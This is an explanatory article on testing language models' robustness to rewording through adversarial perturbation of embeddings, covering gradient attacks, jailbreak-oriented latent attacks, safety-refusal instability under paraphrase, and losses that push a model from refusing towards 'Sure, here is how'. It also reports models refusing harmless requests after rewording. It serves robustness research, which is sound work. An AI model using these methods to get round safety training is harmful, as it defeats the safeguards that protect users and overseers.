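# Testing robustness to rewording with adversarial perturbations of embeddings

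## What the test is and how it differs from other adversarial attacks

Testing robustness to rewording means checking whether an AI model behaves the same way when a request is reworded. Models often fail on very slight changes. A system that answers questions about pictures gave different answers to "What color is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?" Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published this example in a 2018 paper, which Nie (2019) explains for a reading group in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. Ribeiro's team found such pairs by trial and error. They used a translation program to paraphrase each question by turning it into another language and back, then kept the paraphrases that changed the system's answer.

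Adversarial perturbation of embeddings replaces trial and error with a directed search. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called embeddings. A tester can calculate which small shift in those numbers would most change the behaviour of the model being tested (the target model), make that shift, and then look for an ordinary sentence that has the same effect. An input is called adversarial if someone built it to make a model fail. Here, that person is usually trying to find faults before users do.

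### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of numbers, called its input embedding, and the model begins by looking up the embeddings of the tokens it has received. An embedding may hold a few hundred numbers or several thousand. Training sets these numbers, so tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

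Words that appear in similar contexts can have similar embeddings even when their meanings differ. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, listed the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in a conventionally trained classifier of movie reviews and found "bad" among them. The model had first learned to predict words, so it placed the two adjectives close together because they fit in front of the same nouns. A small change to an input embedding can therefore move it from a positive word to a negative one.

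A sentence embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole sentence or paragraph. Some models produce only sentence embeddings, and their developers train them to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Testers usually measure this similarity with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists and equals 1 when they point the same way. To check whether two wordings still mean the same thing, a tester can run both through one of these models and compare their embeddings. This model is called the reference model and is separate from the target. The target also produces its own internal lists, called hidden states, as text passes through its layers. A model's embeddings and hidden states together make up its latent space.

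The search depends on gradients. A model calculates its output from the input embeddings, and a tiny change in one number in an embedding produces a tiny change in the output. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number, where each slope is how fast a chosen score would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes in a single pass back through the model. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with slopes 3 and −4. The gradient then has length 5, and a step of length 0.1 along it adds 0.06 to the first number, subtracts 0.08 from the second and raises the score by about 0.5. No other step of that length raises the score more, as long as the step is short enough for the slopes to stay roughly the same. A step at right angles to the gradient has almost no effect on the score. When there are thousands of numbers, nearly every random direction is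 close to a right angle to the gradient, which is why Miyato and colleagues found random noise so much weaker than a calculated perturbation.

A word can't be changed by a small amount. The model receives it as a position in the vocabulary, which programmers often write as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the word's position and 0 everywhere else. If someone takes the vector for "what", subtracts 0.01 from its 1 and adds 0.01 in the position for "which", the result doesn't represent any word. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) notes that because the set of texts is discrete, a function on it has no derivative. The paper instead uses a continuous relaxation, a smooth substitute for the directions in which one might paraphrase a given text.

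Inside the model, an embedding can take any values, so the search can add a small vector to it, called a perturbation. The result, a continuous variant, almost never matches a row of the embedding table, so although the model can process it, it doesn't correspond to text that anyone could type.

### The test from start to finish

The tester first picks a behaviour with a clear outcome, such as whether an assistant refuses a request, and runs the original wording several times to measure the noise floor, which is how often the behaviour changes without any rewording. A search then adds a perturbation to the input embeddings or a later hidden state, and adjusts it along the gradient to push the target model's score towards the point where its decision changes. The distance to that point is the input's margin. A meaning budget limits how much the search may change the meaning, usually measured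 as a distance in the space of a separate reference model. The tester then turns the continuous variant into a readable sentence, called a decoded variant, for instance by mapping the perturbed embeddings back to real tokens or by using a text autoencoder, a model that encodes sentences as numbers and reconstructs them. The tester gives this sentence to the target model as plain text to see whether the behaviour still changes, and people or other models check that it asks for the same thing as the original. If the sentence passes both checks, the tester has found a blind spot, a wording on which the target fails although it handles the same request in other words, and can then investigate the cause.

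The effect can disappear at any of the later steps. An embedding that turns a refusal into compliance may have no sentence near it. If there is one, the model may still refuse the nearest sentence, or may comply because that sentence is a different request.

### Pixel perturbations

Adversarial examples got their name from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. For an image x, a classifier f and a chosen label l, they minimised the length of r subject to f(x + r) = l, keeping all pixel values in their permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation routine to trade the size of the change against the network's error. The changes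 made the network label everyday pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a person comparing the two versions side by side could hardly tell them apart.

The same paper contains the best early argument for searching for failures instead of sampling at random. A classifier got 51% of handwritten digits right when they were covered in so much random noise that people could barely read them, but it got none of the adversarial versions right, although they looked almost unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues described the failures as pockets that are hard to find by sampling at random around an example, and wrote that the networks have "intrinsic blind spots".

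*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that tiny changes to an input could fool the networks of the time because those networks behaved in a nearly linear way. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs shifts by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have an average size of m, the total moves by ε × m × n. With ε at 0.01, m at 0.5 and a thousand inputs, the total moves by 5, and images have many thousands of inputs. This explanation led to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which uses the sign of the loss's slope at each pixel to move that pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. An ε of 0.25 raised the error of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. For colour photographs, an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that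 an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change a classification.

A "small" change here is one below the precision of the image file. It cannot turn a panda into something else, so nobody needs to check that the picture still shows the same thing. Text has no equivalent guarantee, and much of the work in testing rewording goes into replacing it. The attacker also needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients, although the altered examples sometimes fool other models too. Digits that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool one small network caused a second one to err 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise caused it no errors. A successful attack shows that the classifier is unstable very close to a real image, but not that it will fail on pictures people take. Goodfellow and colleagues made this distinction when they compared the networks to a Potemkin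 village that holds up on naturally occurring data but fails at improbable points.

### Edits to characters and words

Early attacks on text made small edits. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses gradients to choose these edits, even though text cannot change continuously. To estimate how much replacing character a with character b would increase the model's error, it takes the gradient of the error at b's entry in the one-hot vector and subtracts the gradient at a's entry. This ranks every possible swap after one pass through the model, so the attacker does not have to try each one. The estimate is a linear approximation of the effect of a full character swap, so it can be wrong, but it is accurate enough to guide a search. In a report on the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a news classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to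 "Sci/Tech" with 95%. On average, the attack altered about 4% of the characters in a text. People classified the altered texts almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7% against 87.5%.

Swapping whole words proved harder. Ebrahimi's team allowed a swap only when the two words had very similar embeddings (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words. Under these rules, replacing "intriguing" with "interesting" in a lukewarm film review changed the label a sentiment classifier gave it. But with one or two swaps per review, they could change the label of only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

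*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that needs no gradients. It needs only the model's outputs (black-box access), but these must include the model's confidence as well as its label. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the confidence falls. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries up to 50 synonyms for each, dropping those with the wrong part of speech and using a sentence embedding to discard any that change the overall meaning too much. It continues until the label changes. Changing 6.1% of the words in long movie reviews cut the accuracy of BERT, then one of the strongest language models available, from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack took about 1,100 queries per review.

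Better attacking skill probably explains only part of the gap between 2% of reviews and nearly all of them. Both teams attacked the same kind of network, a convolutional classifier, on short film reviews. Jin and colleagues cut its accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8%, but they set a lower similarity threshold for synonyms, 0.7, and changed about 14% of the words, or nearly three in a typical twenty-word review. Their altered reviews had an average sentence similarity of 0.68 to the originals, where identical texts score 1. The two teams used different word embeddings, so their synonym thresholds are not exactly comparable. How often a model fails such a test depends a great deal on how much change of meaning the tester allows, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without that limit.

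Both attacks produce text that people can read and type, although "mooP" looks like a typo. A successful attack shows that a particular spelling or word choice decides the label. Neither attack can reorder a sentence, turn a question into a statement or phrase the idea quite differently, as people often do.

### Paraphrases sampled without a search

The simplest way to cover those changes is to ask a language model for paraphrases and test a model on them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite factual questions and mathematics problems, following instructions such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". They discarded near-copies, then removed rewrites that had changed the question, using a language model and a second program that tests whether each version implies the other. None of the rewrites was designed to make a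 model fail, and the team distinguishes its approach from adversarial perturbation on this basis.

Across 13 models and four sets of questions, average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but individual answers changed far more. For example, Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, had the same accuracy on a test of common misconceptions whether it was scored on the original wording or by majority vote over all the wordings. The two methods led to different verdicts on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Individual models gave conflicting verdicts on up to 47% of the groups of equivalent questions.

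A later paper from the same group, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of wording from chance. It treats "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" as two formulations of one inquiry and measures the share of formulations that a model gets right. The researchers also ran each formulation several times. For Qwen-3 8B on the same test of misconceptions, correctness differed between two runs of identical wording in 6.6% of cases and between two different wordings in 17.2%. Rewording changed correctness more often than rerunning did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test.

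Sampling needs only black-box access, and it produces sentences that a person might plausibly write. It also estimates how common failure is, at least among paraphrases of the kind sampled, which no search can do. But it can easily miss rare failures. If one wording in a thousand breaks a model, ten random paraphrases will miss it 99% of the time. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions about protection, used a model to rewrite 285 questions once each. It kept the 262 rewrites that two independent judges accepted and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. The paper notes that this does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect, and with only one rewrite per question, the result is weak evidence for that claim.

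Searching through embeddings is meant to find failures that sampling misses, while keeping the result as readable as a sampled paraphrase. The table compares the methods. Embedding perturbation has two rows because a success before decoding means something quite different from a success after it.

| Method | What changes | What counts as small | Can a person read or type it? | Access needed | What a success shows |
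|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | Many pixel values, each slightly | The size of the change, often below what the eye can see | The picture looks normal; nobody could make it by hand | White-box, though examples sometimes carry over to other networks | The classifier is unstable very close to a real image |
| Character and word edits | A few characters or words | The number of edits and the similarity of the swapped words | Yes, sometimes with typos or odd phrasing | White-box for HotFlip, confidence scores for TextFooler | One spelling or word choice decides the label |
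| Sampled paraphrases | The whole sentence | Judges agree that the meaning is the same | Yes | Black-box | The model fails on an ordinary wording, with an estimate of how often |
| Embedding perturbation, before decoding | Embeddings or hidden states | The length of the perturbation, or a distance in the reference model's space | No | White-box | The model's internal calculation is sensitive in that direction |
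| Embedding perturbation, after decoding and checking | The whole sentence | The meaning budget, then a check of the finished text | Yes | Usually white-box for the search, black-box to confirm | The model has a blind spot at this wording |

### Forcing an output and finding a wording

Two quite different projects use the machinery of gradients and perturbations, and reports on either can look alike at first glance.

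Some adversarial attacks try to force a chosen output. The ostrich labels are an early case. With language models, the attacker picks an output the model should never produce and adjusts the perturbation until the model is likely to produce it. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, describe most earlier attacks in latent space this way, as well as the defences against them, which mainly address jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and other malicious use. The form of the input hardly matters to the attacker. A string of punctuation that produces the forbidden answer works as well as a normal sentence, since the attacker can copy and paste it.

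The other project is to find ordinary wordings that change the model's behaviour, and the string of punctuation is useless for that. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) requires a paraphrase to keep the core meaning, be grammatical, and make the model's output worse. The models it tests mark the part of a picture that answers a request such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" Its review of existing attacks singles out ARCA, which often succeeds but has no mechanism for preserving meaning and frequently inserts special symbols. ARCA is therefore a strong attack by the standards of the first project but unsuitable as a source of paraphrases.

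Attacks that force an output and tests of rewording have different search objectives. The attack looks for a perturbation that raises the probability of one particular answer, and it limits the perturbation mostly to keep the problem manageable. The rewording test looks for a perturbation that lowers the probability of the model's previous answer, or that changes the answer in any way. It has to limit the change in meaning, because its purpose is to find out whether the answer changes when only the wording does. Forced outputs are a security problem that matters if an attacker looks for them, while sensitivity to rewording can affect an ordinary user who happens to type "which" instead of "what".

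A fluent, natural request is both a jailbreak and a blind spot if the model answers it but refuses the plain version of the same request.

### From training aid to test

Embedding perturbation came into text processing as neither of these projects. When Miyato and colleagues brought adversarial training over from images in 2016, they ran into the problem of one-hot vectors and moved the perturbation one layer in, to the word embeddings. Their formula is still the starting point for much of what followed. Let s be the embeddings of all the words in a text, placed end to end, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The perturbation is then

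r = −ε · g / ‖g‖

Dividing the gradient by its length, ‖g‖, leaves only its direction. The minus sign points the perturbation away from the correct label, and ε sets its size. The classifier was trained to label each text correctly both with and without its perturbation.

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" proposes perturbing embeddings only as a way to make a classifier more stable. It does not treat the method as a model of an attack, because the perturbed embedding matches no word and an outsider presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. On a standard set of movie reviews, a variant that also learns from unlabelled texts cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%, level with the best published result at the time. Every version of the method had a lower error rate than training with random noise.

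The scale of the embeddings matters when they are used for a test, because a model can make a perturbation of fixed size trivial by making its embeddings very large. In that paper, Miyato's team prevented this by rescaling all the embeddings to a common standard. Embeddings don't have a fixed range or a precision set by a file format, as pixels do, so an ε of 5 in one model may not be comparable to an ε of 5 in another.

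A year later, the HotFlip team measured how well training on perturbed embeddings protects a classifier against edits to real text. They trained one news classifier on perturbed embeddings, using their character-level adaptation of Miyato's method, and another on text with characters swapped. Then they attacked both, along with an ordinary classifier, by swapping characters. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary classifier, 87% against the one trained on perturbed embeddings and 69% against the one trained on character swaps. The comparison favours the classifier trained on character swaps, because the attack used the same kind of edit. Even so, training for stability around a point in embedding space gave only modest protection against edits a person could type.

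Researchers have only recently moved from studying stability in general to studying rewording in particular. Fu and Barez treat a perturbed hidden state as a "continuous paraphrase" of the user's request, though they too use it for training and never turn it into a sentence. They looked in latent space because of a pattern they observed in real paraphrases. They took 100 requests with ten human-checked paraphrases each, gave them to Llama-2-13b-chat, and recorded the hidden state of each request halfway through the model. The paraphrase that drew the worst response tended to lie unusually far from the original, and the further away it lay, the more the quality of the response dropped (correlation 0.36). This suggests that the geometry inside a model carries some information about which wordings will draw bad responses, but the result comes from one older model, and the correlation is far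 too weak to identify those wordings by distance alone.

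## Choosing the behaviour to test and measuring change against noise

A search for wordings that change a model's behaviour will nearly always find some, so the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. This means choosing the behaviour, the score that measures it, the size of change that matters, and the rewordings that should not change the behaviour. The tester also has to measure the noise floor, which is how much the score varies by chance.

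### The behaviour and its score

The easiest behaviours to test have outcomes that two people would label the same way, such as whether the assistant refused or whether a sum was right. Free text is harder to test because it changes from run to run. A low similarity score between two responses doesn't show that rewording caused a failure, since responses to the same prompt also differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took 30 open-ended prompts, added four paraphrases of each, and collected 20 responses to every version from each of 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to a prompt and its paraphrases. Running the same prompt again therefore accounted for most of the difference between responses, and rewording added only 0.04.

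A similarity score can also miss a serious change, because texts such as "take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg" are almost identical. A tester who cares about the dose would do better to score it directly. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a summary can likewise stay close to the original overall while a name, number or conclusion changes. They compare responses segment by segment and focus on the segments that change most.

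When no simple rule can score a response, testers usually ask another language model to judge it, so the score depends partly on the judge's instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of the wording of such instructions and found that none consistently increased agreement between different judges. Since there is no known best wording, it is practical to choose one and use it for the whole test.

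The search needs a score that changes smoothly, such as the probability that the model's response begins with a refusal. The final judgement should be based on the whole response, because a search that makes "I can't help with that" less likely may only have found a wording that produces a different refusal. A yes-or-no label makes clear what counts as a change, whereas a graded score needs a threshold, and choosing it after seeing the results could make almost any model look stable or unstable.

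### Which rewordings should make no difference

Some pairs of requests look like paraphrases but deserve different responses. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests 46 models on "cousin prompts", which differ in nuance. A model could answer two cousins differently and be right both times, so the paper measures whether it succeeds on all of them rather than whether its answers match. For a test of rewording, the tester has to decide which differences are irrelevant, such as typos, tone, word order and perhaps the language of the request.

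The type of alteration can matter more than the choice of model. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the accuracy lost under the most damaging alteration of each type. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 percentage points to typos, spacing errors and similar edits, but only 0.4 to paraphrases. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to the first type and 5.7 to paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made some questions easier by standardising their language. They ran each version only once, so their figures include run-to-run variation.

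### The noise floor

A model can respond differently to the same text. Most systems choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but the hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the rounding differences can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. If another model judges the responses, its labels can vary too.

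Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of requests received more than one label at temperature 0, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1. For Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0, at least nine of the 81 requests whose label changed did so through judging noise alone.

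Small amounts of noise accumulate when a test uses many wordings. If each run has a chance p of failing at random, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of m runs fails is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If p is 2%, the chance of at least one change in five runs is 9.6%. Faghih and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated a whole school mathematics test at temperature 0. Only 1.2% to 2.3% of individual answers switched between right and wrong, but the share of wordings a model got right changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of questions.

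A fair comparison sets five wordings against five runs of one wording. Faghih's team made this comparison and found that models answered fewer questions correctly all five times when the wording varied. The drop ranged from 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and test, and it was statistically reliable in all but one.

*Compared to What?* (2026) adds a second baseline for tests of one particular change, such as giving a medical query an uncertain tone. The effect should exceed both the noise from repeated runs and the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. Some effects in that study exceeded the noise but not the effect of a paraphrase. A search guided by gradients should also be compared with ordinary paraphrases, because it has added nothing if an equal number of them produces as many failures.

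### Average, worst-case and union measures

Suppose a tester gives a model five requests in four wordings each and marks every response as a pass or a fail.

| Request | Standard | Casual | Formal | As a question | Fails in any wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 2 | fail | pass | fail | pass | yes |
| 3 | pass | fail | pass | pass | yes |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail | pass | yes |
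| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | no |
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The average failure rate is 4 failures in 20 responses, or 20%. The formal wording has the highest failure rate of any single wording, at 40%. The union failure rate, which counts a request as failed if any wording fails, is 3 of 5, or 60%. Two of those three requests passed in the standard wording, so the standard test would have missed failures in 40% of the requests.

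The average in this example equals the standard failure rate, even though most of the requests depend on wording, because the changes cancel out, as they did in Faghih's results. The null result in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* is also an average, which is another reason to be cautious about it.

"Worst case" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the one form with the most failures across all requests, as in the table, or the worst wording of each request separately, which is the same as the union when marks are pass or fail. The first meaning works only if every request appears in the same set of forms. Free paraphrases don't meet this condition, because the third paraphrase of one request doesn't correspond to the third paraphrase of another.

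A union can only grow as the tester adds wordings, so it means little without their number. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tracked how many distinct answers models gave as the number of paraphrases rose to five. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order produced nearly the same curve, which suggests that the number of wordings matters more than which ones come first. Faghih and colleagues give a formula for comparing tests of different sizes. If a model succeeds on c of m wordings, the chance that it succeeds on all of k wordings picked at random from them is

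C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. A model that handles eight of ten wordings has a 56/252, or 22%, chance of handling five random ones. That request would fail a five-wording union test 78% of the time.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. On a benchmark where models must call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini, released in 2026, and the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B succeeded about equally often on average across wordings. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 percentage points more likely to succeed on all five wordings, but 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one. A user who can check the result and try again might prefer Qwen, while someone building an automated system would want GPT-5.4-Mini. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write paraphrases that cause factual errors, reports that stronger models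 make fewer mistakes on any single paraphrase but still fail in the worst case. The paper counts a failure only if a judge accepts the paraphrase as equivalent to the original and the answer is wrong.

### An early benchmark of worst-case wording

The 100 requests that Fu and Barez used to measure distances between paraphrases come from the RobustAlpacaEval benchmark (RobustAlpaca for short). Cao, Cai and colleagues built it in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) because most earlier tests reworded only the general instruction, such as "act as a customer service representative", and not the user's specific request. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people then revised them for meaning and fluency.

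Cao's team scored a response by the probability that a GPT-4 evaluator would prefer it to GPT-4's own response, so 50% means the two are equally good. They took the lowest and highest scores among the eleven wordings of each request, then averaged the lowest scores and the highest scores separately across requests. Llama-2-70b-chat scored 32% on the original wordings, 9% on the worst and 55% on the best. Larger Llama models scored higher on average than smaller ones, but their scores varied at least as much with wording.

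The worst wording also differed from model to model. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and all seven models had the same one for almost none. A list of wordings that one model handles badly is therefore of little use for testing another, so each new model needs its own search.

The gap between 9% and 55% overstates the effect of wording if the responses or the evaluator's preferences vary by chance. Even if wording had no effect, the highest and lowest of eleven noisy scores would differ. If each score had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that gap would average about 16 points.

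### Safety scores in five wordings

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied a union measure to refusals and checked it against a noise floor. They took 370 harmful requests from two public safety benchmarks and prepared five forms of each: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a version mixing the two languages, and an indirect version. Five models received identical texts under the same system prompt at temperature 0. A Claude model judged whether each response gave practically useful harmful content, and none of the tested models came from Claude's developer.

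The table gives the results as percentages. The last column comes from a separate set of 250 harmless requests that a model should answer.

| Model | Unsafe in standard wording | Unsafe in worst single form | Unsafe in any form (union) | Safe in standard wording, unsafe in another | Harmless requests refused only after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
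| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the standard one, only six showed a statistically reliable difference, and in five of those the rewording made the model safer. Different requests failed in different forms, so the share of requests that failed in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share that failed in the worst single form. The first share can never be lower than the second, so the finding is the size of the gap.

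A model tested on five wordings of a request has five chances to fail at random. To measure how often this happens, Zhou's team ran the standard wording of each of the 370 requests five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's text changed in 98% of the repeats, but neither model produced a new unsafe response. Zero in 370 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, well below the 9.2% and 6.2% rates of new failures when the wording changed.

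This is good evidence that wording caused the new failures in those two models, but it covers only temperature 0 and leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the largest gap. The paper also argues that with five independent draws at the observed failure rates, 26% to 58% of requests would fail at least once, far above the actual 12% to 28%. That argument is weaker because repeated runs of one wording wouldn't be independent either. Borderline requests would fail repeatedly, while most requests would never fail.

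The zero is compatible with Larsen's 5% to 12% because the two studies counted different things. Larsen counted any movement among three labels, including from refusal to partial compliance, while Zhou and colleagues counted only new unsafe responses. Larsen's requests also included 112 about copyrighted material, and 89% of those were unstable across runs and temperatures. Zhou's four categories cover physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence, but not copyright. A noise floor is specific to one combination of model, settings, requests and labels, so a tester has to measure it for each new combination instead of using a published figure.

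The results on harmless requests suggest that rewording makes behaviour unstable in both directions rather than specifically weakening safety training. After rewording, two of the five models began refusing a larger share of the harmless requests than the share of harmful requests they began answering unsafely. However, the two sets of requests cover different topics, and the repeated runs included only the harmful ones.

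On average, testing one form found 53% of the requests in a model's union, and testing three found 85%. These figures may not hold for forms other than the five in the study, particularly as three of the four rewordings came from the same translation software. Changes in meaning explain little of the result. When Zhou's team counted only the versions that their judge accepted as the same request, the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the unions for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same. However, such judgments also contain errors.

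### Whether rigid scoring explains the sensitivity

A model may give the same correct answer to two wordings of a prompt but be marked wrong on one because the scoring program doesn't recognise the answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring errors explain much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions.

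One common scoring method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Scored this way on a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model instead compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from scoring with a language model.

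Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, support the objection with a controlled experiment. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both had seen the same facts. On easy science questions, the English model scored 5.3 percentage points higher when answers were scored by probability, but the models scored 33.1% and 33.2% when they wrote out their answers. Replacing only the correct option with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability raised the accuracy of the smallest English model by about 8 points. Models with 70 and 120 billion parameters were similarly sensitive to wording.

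But in Hua and colleagues' own data, better scoring doesn't remove the effect for individual questions. Human raters marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness changed at least once across the templates for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of those from the hardest science benchmark.

Zhou's noise floor of zero doesn't answer the objection, because a rigid scoring program that misreads an answer will misread it the same way every time. Repeated runs would show no noise, and a new wording that changed the answer's format would look like a real change in behaviour.

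Zhou and colleagues' scoring method is a better defence. Their judge assessed each response as a whole, and it agreed closely with a person who labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They also tried a program that looked for set phrases, but it labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe, so rigid scoring would have hidden nearly all of the sensitivity in this study instead of creating it. Some judging error probably remains, since kappa was 0.92 for English responses but 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed-language ones.

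The objection is therefore strong against studies that vary the answer format and score answers by probability or fixed patterns, and much weaker against studies that score answers by reading them. A tester can check for this problem by reading the two responses behind each reported change. The scoring is at fault if both responses mean the same thing but only one passed.

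## Searching for a perturbation with gradients

Once the tester has chosen a behaviour and a score, the standard way to search for a perturbation is projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds a set length. The model's weights stay fixed.

### Writing the behaviour as a loss

The tester first writes the behaviour as a loss, which serves as the smooth score that the search needs. For a language model, this is usually the negative log-probability of a particular response y to the request x:

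L(y) = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response, and the loss rises as the response becomes less likely. If the model gives the three tokens of a response the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 1.02.

An untargeted search raises the loss of the model's original response without specifying a replacement. A targeted search lowers the loss of a different response that the tester chose in advance. For example, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) pushes a model towards agreeing with undesirable statements from a personality test.

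An untargeted search can find failures that nobody thought of, which is useful for testing robustness to rewording. But it may only make the model rephrase its response, or scramble the input so that the model outputs nonsense. A targeted search mostly avoids both problems, but it finds only the failure that the tester specified. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) combines the two by raising L(y) − L(y′), where y is a harmless response and y′ a harmful one. To test refusals, y could be the opening "I can't help with that" and y′ could be "Sure, here is how".

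Some models produce a score instead of text, which makes the loss simpler. A reward model, for instance, rates responses so that developers can train other models on the ratings. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the difference between the ratings of two responses as the loss and stops the search when the model's preference reverses.

### Projected gradient descent

Let e be the embeddings of all the tokens in the request, placed end to end, and let δ be the perturbation. The search repeats five steps:

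1. Run the model on e + δ and calculate the loss.
2. Use backpropagation to find the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Rescale g to a chosen length α, the step size.
4. Add the result to δ, or subtract it if the aim is to lower the loss.
5. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, a method for training language models on perturbed word embeddings, write the update as

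δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖)

where Π is the projection in step 5. It leaves a vector v unchanged if ‖v‖ ≤ ε and otherwise replaces it with ε · v / ‖v‖. The length ‖v‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in v. The permitted region is therefore a ball of radius ε around the original embeddings. Although the method is called "descent", this version climbs, because the search wants a higher loss.

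Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and a classifier multiplies them by the weights 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results and subtracts 0.5. The score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the model refuses, and a negative one means it complies. The gradient of the score is the pair of weights, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A step of length 0.5 against the gradient subtracts 0.3 from the first number and 0.4 from the second. It reaches (0.7, 0.1), where the score is 0.42 + 0.08 − 0.5 = 0, on the decision boundary.

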